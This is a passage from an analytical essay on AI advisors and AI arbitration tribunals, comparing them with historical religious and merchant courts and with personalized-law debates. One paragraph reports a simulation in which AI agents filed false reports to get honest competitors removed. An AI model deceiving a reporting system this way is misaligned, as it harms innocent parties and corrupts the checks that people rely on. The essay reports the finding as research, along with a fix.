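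Take a claimant with a chance p of winning a sum D, who pays a fee c and doesn't get it back. The claim is worth bringing if

D > c/p.

The table assumes an even chance of winning and ignores lawyers and the claimant's own time.

| Forum | Claimant's fee | Smallest claim worth bringing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AAA case, arbitrator paid $1,500 | $3,275 | $6,550 |
| AAA AI Arbitrator | $2,500 | $5,000 |
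| One person's share in an AAA mass arbitration | $350 at most | $700 |
| The $20 tribunal that Daniel and Yusuf's advisors proposed | $20 | $40 |

If the loser has to repay the winner's fee, as an arbitrator can order, each of these minimum claims halves. Either way, the AI Arbitrator adds only a narrow range of disputes, from about $5,000 to $6,550 if the winner doesn't recover the fee. Yusuf's $800 deposit is far below that range. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* gives $350 as the most an individual pays. Yusuf could afford that, but the fee is so low only because the company on the other side pays nearly all the real cost, and Daniel isn't a company.

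Most of the remaining price probably pays for the human arbitrator. At $300 an hour, $20 buys four minutes of an arbitrator's time, so a $20 award must come from a machine that nobody has checked or from a volunteer. The legal requirement for a human decision-maker therefore also sets a minimum price, and courts that insist on thorough review will raise it.

Some disputes are already cheap to bring. New York City's small claims court charges $15 to file a claim of up to $1,000, because taxpayers cover the rest. An AI tribunal could spare Yusuf the evening in a waiting room, but it could hardly charge less. Public courts may also speed up. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that Clio, an AI company, has hired Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, to run its judiciary business.

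Besides price, another obstacle is getting both sides to agree to a hearing. Daniel already has the $800, so he gains nothing by agreeing to a quick, cheap hearing that he might lose. He will refuse unless his neighbours would think badly of him for it. The AI Arbitrator's months without an award suggest that this seriously limits any forum that depends on consent after a dispute has started. The limit disappears when one side obtains consent in advance, in the small print of a lease or job contract.

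In mass arbitration, cheap adjudication would shift leverage from workers to companies. If 10,000 workers file identical claims and arbitrators cost $1,500 per claim, the company owes $15 million before any claim is decided, which is why companies settle. If AI reduced the arbitrator's part to a $100 review, the bill would be $1 million and the company could afford to fight every claim. More workers would get a decision, but whether they got more money would depend on how the arbitrators ruled. Fewer companies would feel forced to drop their arbitration clauses, as Amazon did.

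### Who could open a forum, and who writes its rules

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) limits its AI to a defined set of sources and instructs it with carefully written prompts, according to its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*. Whoever chooses those sources and writes those prompts has considerable power over the results. A human arbitrator with an odd view of frost damage affects only their own cases, but one sentence in a prompt could change every draft on the platform overnight. However, if the AAA published its prompts, contractors would know more about how it decides frost cases than they could learn from the habits of individual arbitrators.

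The same method would work with other sources. A mosque could give a general-purpose model a set of Islamic legal texts and a page of instructions about deposits and repairs, and a synagogue could do the same with rabbinic rulings. Neither would need 1,500 old awards, since current models can read and apply texts of that length. In *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association said it expected later versions of its system to deal with "cultural nuances", but it didn't explain whether that meant understanding the parties better or applying different standards to them.

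No religious court is publicly known to let an AI decide cases, though religious chatbots such as Father Justin give advice. Cost can't be the main reason courts don't use AI judges, at least for divorce, because English sharia councils already charge as little as £100. People pay these councils for a divorce that the wife's family will accept, and an AI can't provide that.

Disputes over money seem a likelier place to start. If two members of Yusuf's mosque quarrelled over an $800 deposit, a busy imam with no legal training could ask a model to draft a ruling, then review it and sign it. Both men would probably accept the ruling because they trust the imam. They might never learn that an AI had written it. The AAA's guidance requires its arbitrators to disclose their use of AI, but no comparable institution oversees an imam.

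## What does this research predict for AI advisors and AI tribunals?

An imam who signed AI-drafted rulings would run much the same kind of tribunal that religious communities and merchants have run for centuries, only faster and more cheaply. Their experience is therefore some guide to what AI tribunals would do. The table shows how far eight earlier arrangements met the four conditions for stable coexistence.

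| | People agree who decides what | Minimum rules and outside review | People can leave at a bearable cost | The group applies its own sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon around 820 | Yes | Weak | No | Hardly |
| Ottoman Empire | Partly | Weak | Non-Muslims only, at some risk | Yes |
| Afghanistan, 2001–2021 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Western Thrace before 2018 | No | Yes, but slow | No | Courts did it |
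| England's religious tribunals | Mostly | Yes, for people who go to court | In law, less in practice | Mainly on marriage |
| St. Ives fair | After 1255 | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| New York diamond dealers | Yes | Yes | Harder for brokers than dealers | Yes, until the trade declined |
| American mandatory arbitration | Poorly | Weak | Rarely | No |

Of the eight cases, only Afghanistan ended in war, and it had neither an agreement about who decided what nor an outside review that both sides accepted. Strong sanctions don't seem dangerous by themselves, since the diamond dealers had them and coexisted peacefully with the state's courts. Weak review and difficulty leaving mostly hurt individuals, such as the Thracian widow, but the arrangements themselves lasted. Agreement on who decides therefore seems to help most in keeping peace between groups, while outside review and the ability to leave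 seem to help most in protecting their members. Eight hand-picked cases can't prove this, and the presence of foreign armies in Afghanistan could also help explain the war there.

AI advisors and AI tribunals fit the conditions very differently. The last two rows below are hypothetical.

| | People agree who decides what | Minimum rules and outside review | People can leave at a bearable cost | Own sanctions |
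|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal AI advisor | It decides nothing | Company rules, one answer at a time | Yes | No |
| The AAA's AI Arbitrator | Yes, both sides consent | Weak on mistakes of law | Only before consenting | No |
| AI tribunal in a company's standard contract | Poorly | Weak | Rarely | Sometimes, by closing accounts |
| A congregation's AI tribunal | Among members | Only if a member sues | Often costly | Yes |

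### What is likely to happen, and how to tell

Advice alone is unlikely to create a rival legal order, because it brings no sanctions. Daniel's advisor can make him surer that he may keep the deposit, but it can't make anyone on the street treat Yusuf as the one in the wrong. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot's effect on how much punishment people wanted was no longer detectable two weeks later. Advice is more likely to make people more stubborn, and so to cause more quarrels within congregations as well as between them. Surveys would then show more disagreement within each congregation, while the average views of different congregations stayed about as far apart as before. If a congregation handed out custom instructions and then shunned people who ignored the answers, that would be evidence against this prediction.

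Cheap tribunals should mostly strengthen groups that can already punish their members, because AI makes it cheaper to reach a decision but not to get the loser to obey it. Suppose an AI tribunal orders Daniel to pay $800. If the only penalty for ignoring it is a few cold looks, which he would pay $50 to avoid, he keeps the money. If the claimant belongs to his congregation, and losing its company would be as bad for him as losing $5,000, he pays. New forums should therefore appear first in congregations, trade clubs and online marketplaces, where losers should pay without a court's help. Such groups would also start ruling on small quarrels that members used to let drop, so members would live under the group's rules more of the time. But a group whose membership is losing value, as membership in the diamond dealers' club was, would gain little from a cheaper arbitrator.

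Company-run AI tribunals would probably do more to reduce public rulings than to create new norms. They would apply the same wage and consumer statutes as the courts, and they would weaken mass arbitration by making each claim cheap for companies to fight. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, says legal doctrine could become more centralized and brittle as AI agents take over interpreting it. Millions of decisions might then repeat old precedents that no judge had reconsidered. Evidence of this effect would be fewer published rulings on common questions, such as unpaid log-in time, while complaints to regulators held steady. If complaints fell as well, companies might be obeying the law more often. Kolt also expects AI agents to use the courts, which could produce more rulings.

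Shared norms are most likely to fragment where nobody outside a group reviews its decisions. Decisions about unregistered marriages in England already go unreviewed by outsiders, and AI could add many disputes about money that are too small for anyone to appeal. The sign of this would be two bodies giving opposite decisions about the same marriage or debt, with no court asked to choose between them. Court records wouldn't show this, so researchers would have to ask people about their last dispute and who settled it.

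Disputes between members of different communities, though, should go unresolved more often than they produce conflicting awards, because either side can refuse the other's tribunal. People who can't get redress from outsiders have a reason to deal with members of their own community instead. An early warning of this would be landlords, lenders and employers choosing members of their own faith more often in places where religious tribunals had become cheap. An accessible small claims court would weaken the effect, as long as people still used it.

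### Can rules made for one person coordinate strangers?

An AI advisor that gave every user a different rule would resemble personalized law, an idea legal scholars have debated for years. *Personalized Law: Different Rules for Different People* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2021) proposes using data about individuals to tailor the law to them. *What Is Personalized Law?* (Ben-Shahar, 2022) gives the examples of lower speed limits for dangerous drivers and a longer right to cancel a purchase for less educated buyers. Ben-Shahar argues that treating people identically when they differ in relevant ways is itself unequal. He accepts that personalization has limits, and that it suits constitutional rights poorly, for example, because one person's right to vote or speak is valuable to everyone else.

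Ben-Shahar lists the loss of social coordination as one of the difficulties, and Hellgardt treats it as a central one in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*. If every driver on a motorway had a personal speed limit, nobody could tell whether the car overtaking them was breaking the law. Hellgardt adds that one person's needs can't settle a conflict between two people, so any tailoring would have to consider both. A deposit rule adjusted only to Yusuf's income would not account for Daniel's.

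Tailoring need not go that far. In *Law is Impersonal*, Endicott discusses an example from Ben-Shahar and Porat's book in which David is fined $97 for parking and a poorer friend is fined $39 in the same neighbourhood. If a published rule multiplies the basic fine by 2.5 for high earners, Endicott says, both men are under one general law, and he thinks it might be a better one. But he rejects a system in which an algorithm works out what each person can afford and nobody can state the rule it applied. He also quotes Ben-Shahar and Porat's concession that it would be a disaster to let some people drive on the left.

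The boycott model supports Endicott's distinction, because it doesn't require every seller to have the same duties. Ines could rule that a large wholesaler must deliver on time and that a one-man shop may be two days late. The mechanics could still act together, and the sellers could predict her rulings. If she instead relied on hundreds of facts about each seller, the mechanics would have to ask her about every delivery and take her word for the answer, unless they could see the seller's private data. *The Law between Singularity and Equality* (Busch and Hellgardt, 2026) points out that a uniform rule protects privacy as well as equality, because it leaves most facts about a person out of the decision.

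Personalized law would also make it harder for ordinary people to help enforce the law. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment on the book, argues that uniform rules make injustice easier to detect and that personalization undermines the social enforcement of rights. Yusuf's colleagues at the warehouse can spot underpayment by comparing pay slips because the same overtime rule covers them all. If each had a personal rule, a lower payment might be lawful.

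One remedy might be to publish an algorithm's objectives and their relative weight. In *The Plausibility of Algorithmic Legal Commands*, Ben-Shahar (2026) explains that a legislature would have to state both before an algorithm could tailor a rule, and he asks whether this is possible or even desirable. Publishing them would let outsiders test the system with invented cases, but they would still struggle to predict its ruling on a neighbour whose circumstances they didn't know.

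The legal scholar Verstein argues that private lawmakers are often better placed than the state to personalize law. Daniel and Yusuf's rental agreement was already a rule made for two people, and it did no harm because only they and a judge needed to know it. Tailoring causes trouble when strangers have to react to a breach, so a tribunal that relies on shunning to enforce its rulings has more reason to keep its rules uniform than one that relies on a state court.

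For advisors, the most promising idea is to personalize the explanation but not the rule. *Transforming Norms* (Toivonen, Ketola and Haapio, 2025) recommends this for legal information, since AI can put a credit agreement into plain language and relate it to the reader's finances. In the garage example, Daniel's advisor could explain the local law on wear and tear by comparing it with rabbinic rules on damage, and Yusuf's could compare it with Islamic ones. Both men would learn the same rule, and each would know that the other could have learned it too.

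### Where the comparison with history weakens

In 1998 Joel Reidenberg coined "Lex Informatica", after *lex mercatoria* (merchant law), for the rules that computer network design imposes on users. Katyal's *Lex Reformatica* (2022) finds that under the light regulation of the following decades, the growth of private rules often weakened privacy, equality and due process. The account of medieval merchant law that inspired the comparison was also largely wrong, so any parallel with the past needs checking for what has changed.

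AI can explain one legal order to people who live under another. Innkeepers and brokers did this for foreign merchants in Bruges, and a chatbot could do it for anybody with a phone. It could interpret for a Timorese villager facing a trial in Portuguese, or tell a wife in Birmingham which legal rights a civil marriage would give her that a religious ceremony doesn't.

This help would also make it cheaper to leave. In the earlier example, the widow would accept 30 percent of the field from the chief. If an AI system prepared her papers and cut the cost of going to court from 10 percent of the field to 2, she could insist on 38 percent. The chief would give up to 40 percent, so he would agree and she would not have to sue. None of the historical tribunals faced members who could all get cheap legal help against them. But AI does nothing about the harm of being shunned, so even a perfect translation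 of her rights may change little for a woman whose family would cut her off.

An AI advisor also has no community to hold it accountable or help enforce its rulings. A rabbi who told Daniel he could keep the deposit would have to face the congregation if the ruling caused a scandal, and the congregation would help enforce a ruling it respected. The company that supplies Daniel's chatbot may also be advising Yusuf. Rival legal orders have usually had their own judges and teachers, so a single supplier serving all of them is new, and its tendencies and mistakes would push them in the same direction.

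### AI agents that can punish

The claim that advice brings no sanctions holds only while AI systems just talk. Many people may soon use AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for them, and the sanction in the boycott model is refusing to deal with somebody. Suppose Yusuf and Marta both let agents order their parts. If the agents compare only price and quality, the wholesaler can cheat one mechanic without losing the other's business. Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that replacing human trading partners with AI ones on a large scale would weaken everyone's reason to obey the law, unless the agents also refused to deal with people who flout it.

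Agents would therefore need what the essay calls normative competence, the ability to notice a sanction, work out which act caused it and change their behavior. One of its examples is a purchasing agent for a large retailer. A supplier has won a small claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants the money before delivering more goods. The agent can pay promptly or use the retailer's size to stall, and thousands of small decisions like this determine whether court judgments have any effect.

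Current models are not very good at reading a group's norms. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated shops and cafés where the other characters enforced an arbitrary hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. Anyone who broke the rule got a visible red cross. After 200 steps of practice, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3 percent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, or 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule. The best human attempts succeeded 88 percent of the time, but that figure excludes everyone's weaker attempts.

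The models learned mainly from their own punishments and hardly at all from watching others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but changed its mind only after it was penalized itself. This is a serious weakness in an agent acting for a newcomer, because breaking a rule to learn it may harm the newcomer. Learning is harder in real communities, where sanctions are often delayed and private. Newer models may do better.

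Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a different failure. Their newcomer joined a debate among AI agents that ignored any message that broke a secret rule, such as one requiring a particular symbol. When the group also had harmless verbal habits, the newcomer tended to copy those too, even when the researchers penalized it for this. An agent that confused habits with obligations might tell Yusuf that his mosque forbids what its members merely don't do. Communities could then look stricter and further apart than they are.

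Agents that enforced norms well would bring their own dangers. People let many breaches pass because a boycott is a nuisance, but that wouldn't deter an agent. If three hundred members of a mosque told their agents to avoid any firm that charged interest, a local supplier that did so might lose them all within a day. Sanctions would then back up advice, as they don't today, and this is the most plausible way for the first prediction to fail. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms that emerge among agents without oversight may become entrenched and exclude those who don't conform.

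Agents can also abuse sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated markets in which agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and any report removed the accused. Badly behaved agents filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of the three settings the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. A version that tracked each agent's reliability and raised the penalty for repeated false reports halved the wrongful removals while catching as many real offenders. In the past, village elders and trade clubs could usually judge an accuser's character, and a system of agents would need another way to assess accusers.

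Hadfield and her co-authors propose new bodies called Model Specification Institutions, which would do for agents what Ines does for the mechanics. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a standard and publish examples of acts that meet it. An unsure agent could send a question and immediately get a ruling from a human jury or a system trained to predict a jury's ruling. A retailers' association might run such an institution to stop members' agents from dropping a supplier under political pressure. But a mosque or a political party could set one up too. The essay relies on an overarching institution to decide what each may govern, which requires the agreement that Afghanistan never had.

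Agents also have to be identifiable before anyone can shun them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) wants governments to set up systems for registering and identifying agents, much as they register companies and cars. The American Arbitration Association already presents itself, in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, as a neutral convener for the legal infrastructure of trade between agents. Which body the main agent developers end up consulting will be a good sign of who decides what.

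### Safeguards, and the case against each

Court review has the best record. It restored the Thracian widow's rights, and it makes tribunals behave better even in cases that nobody appeals. Judges have begun to apply it to AI, as in the Canadian case, and Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) links AI to a rise in challenges to awards. But review helps only people who sue, and few people will hire a lawyer over $800. Stricter review would also raise the price of each decision and put small disputes out of reach again. A regulator could check a random sample instead. If a tribunal made 10,000 awards a year and an inspector read 200 of them at $150 each, the cost would be $3 an award. But England's government rejected a supervisory body for sharia councils because supervision would have made them look official, and the same objection would apply to AI tribunals.

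Publishing awards would address the lack of public rulings from private judges. The old obstacle was the cost of writing a reasoned opinion, and AI can write one for almost nothing. Boyd's plan for anonymous summaries in Ontario is one possible model, but everyone in a congregation of two hundred would recognize a dispute from a detail such as the oil on the garage floor. The diamond dealers' club kept an award secret if the loser paid, which gave losers a reason to pay that publishing every award would remove. Publication might even widen divisions. If the mosque and the synagogue each published their rulings on deposits, each group could follow its own standard more exactly, and the two standards might drift apart unless some court reconciled them.

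A right to a human forum means that nobody has to accept an AI's decision. Its closest precedents are the Greek law of 2018 on muftis and the American law of 2022 on sexual harassment claims. Both leave a person free to refuse, but that does little for a woman whose relatives expect her to accept. Human judges can also be unfair, as Christians found in the Istanbul courts. And if the human forum took a year and the AI took a weekend, people short of money would choose the AI anyway. It matters more that the alternative is public, cheap and open to review than that it is human.

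The Burgundian kingdom, the Ottoman Empire and the town of Bruges each sent disputes between communities to one set of courts, but those courts belonged to the stronger side. Sending disputes this way also requires officials to decide who belongs to which community, and Greek judges used that kind of label to defeat Molla Sali's will. A simpler rule would avoid these labels by sending every dispute to the ordinary court unless both sides chose another forum after the dispute arose. It would not help people who never go to court, and companies that now rely on arbitration clauses would fight it.

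Shared defaults for advisors would act earliest, before a disagreement became a dispute. Unless a user asked for something else, every advisor would state the local law and say how the other side would probably see the matter. History offers no close parallel, though the standard partnership contracts that traders copied in Genoa and Pisa show that people will adopt a common form voluntarily. But whoever writes the default gains influence over a billion people, and a mistake in it spreads everywhere at once. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs so rigidly that they remove members of a minority who have reclaimed the word. Users could also switch the default off with one line of custom instructions. A default limited to the local law and the other side's likely view would be less likely to make everyone think alike than one that told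 both sides who was right.
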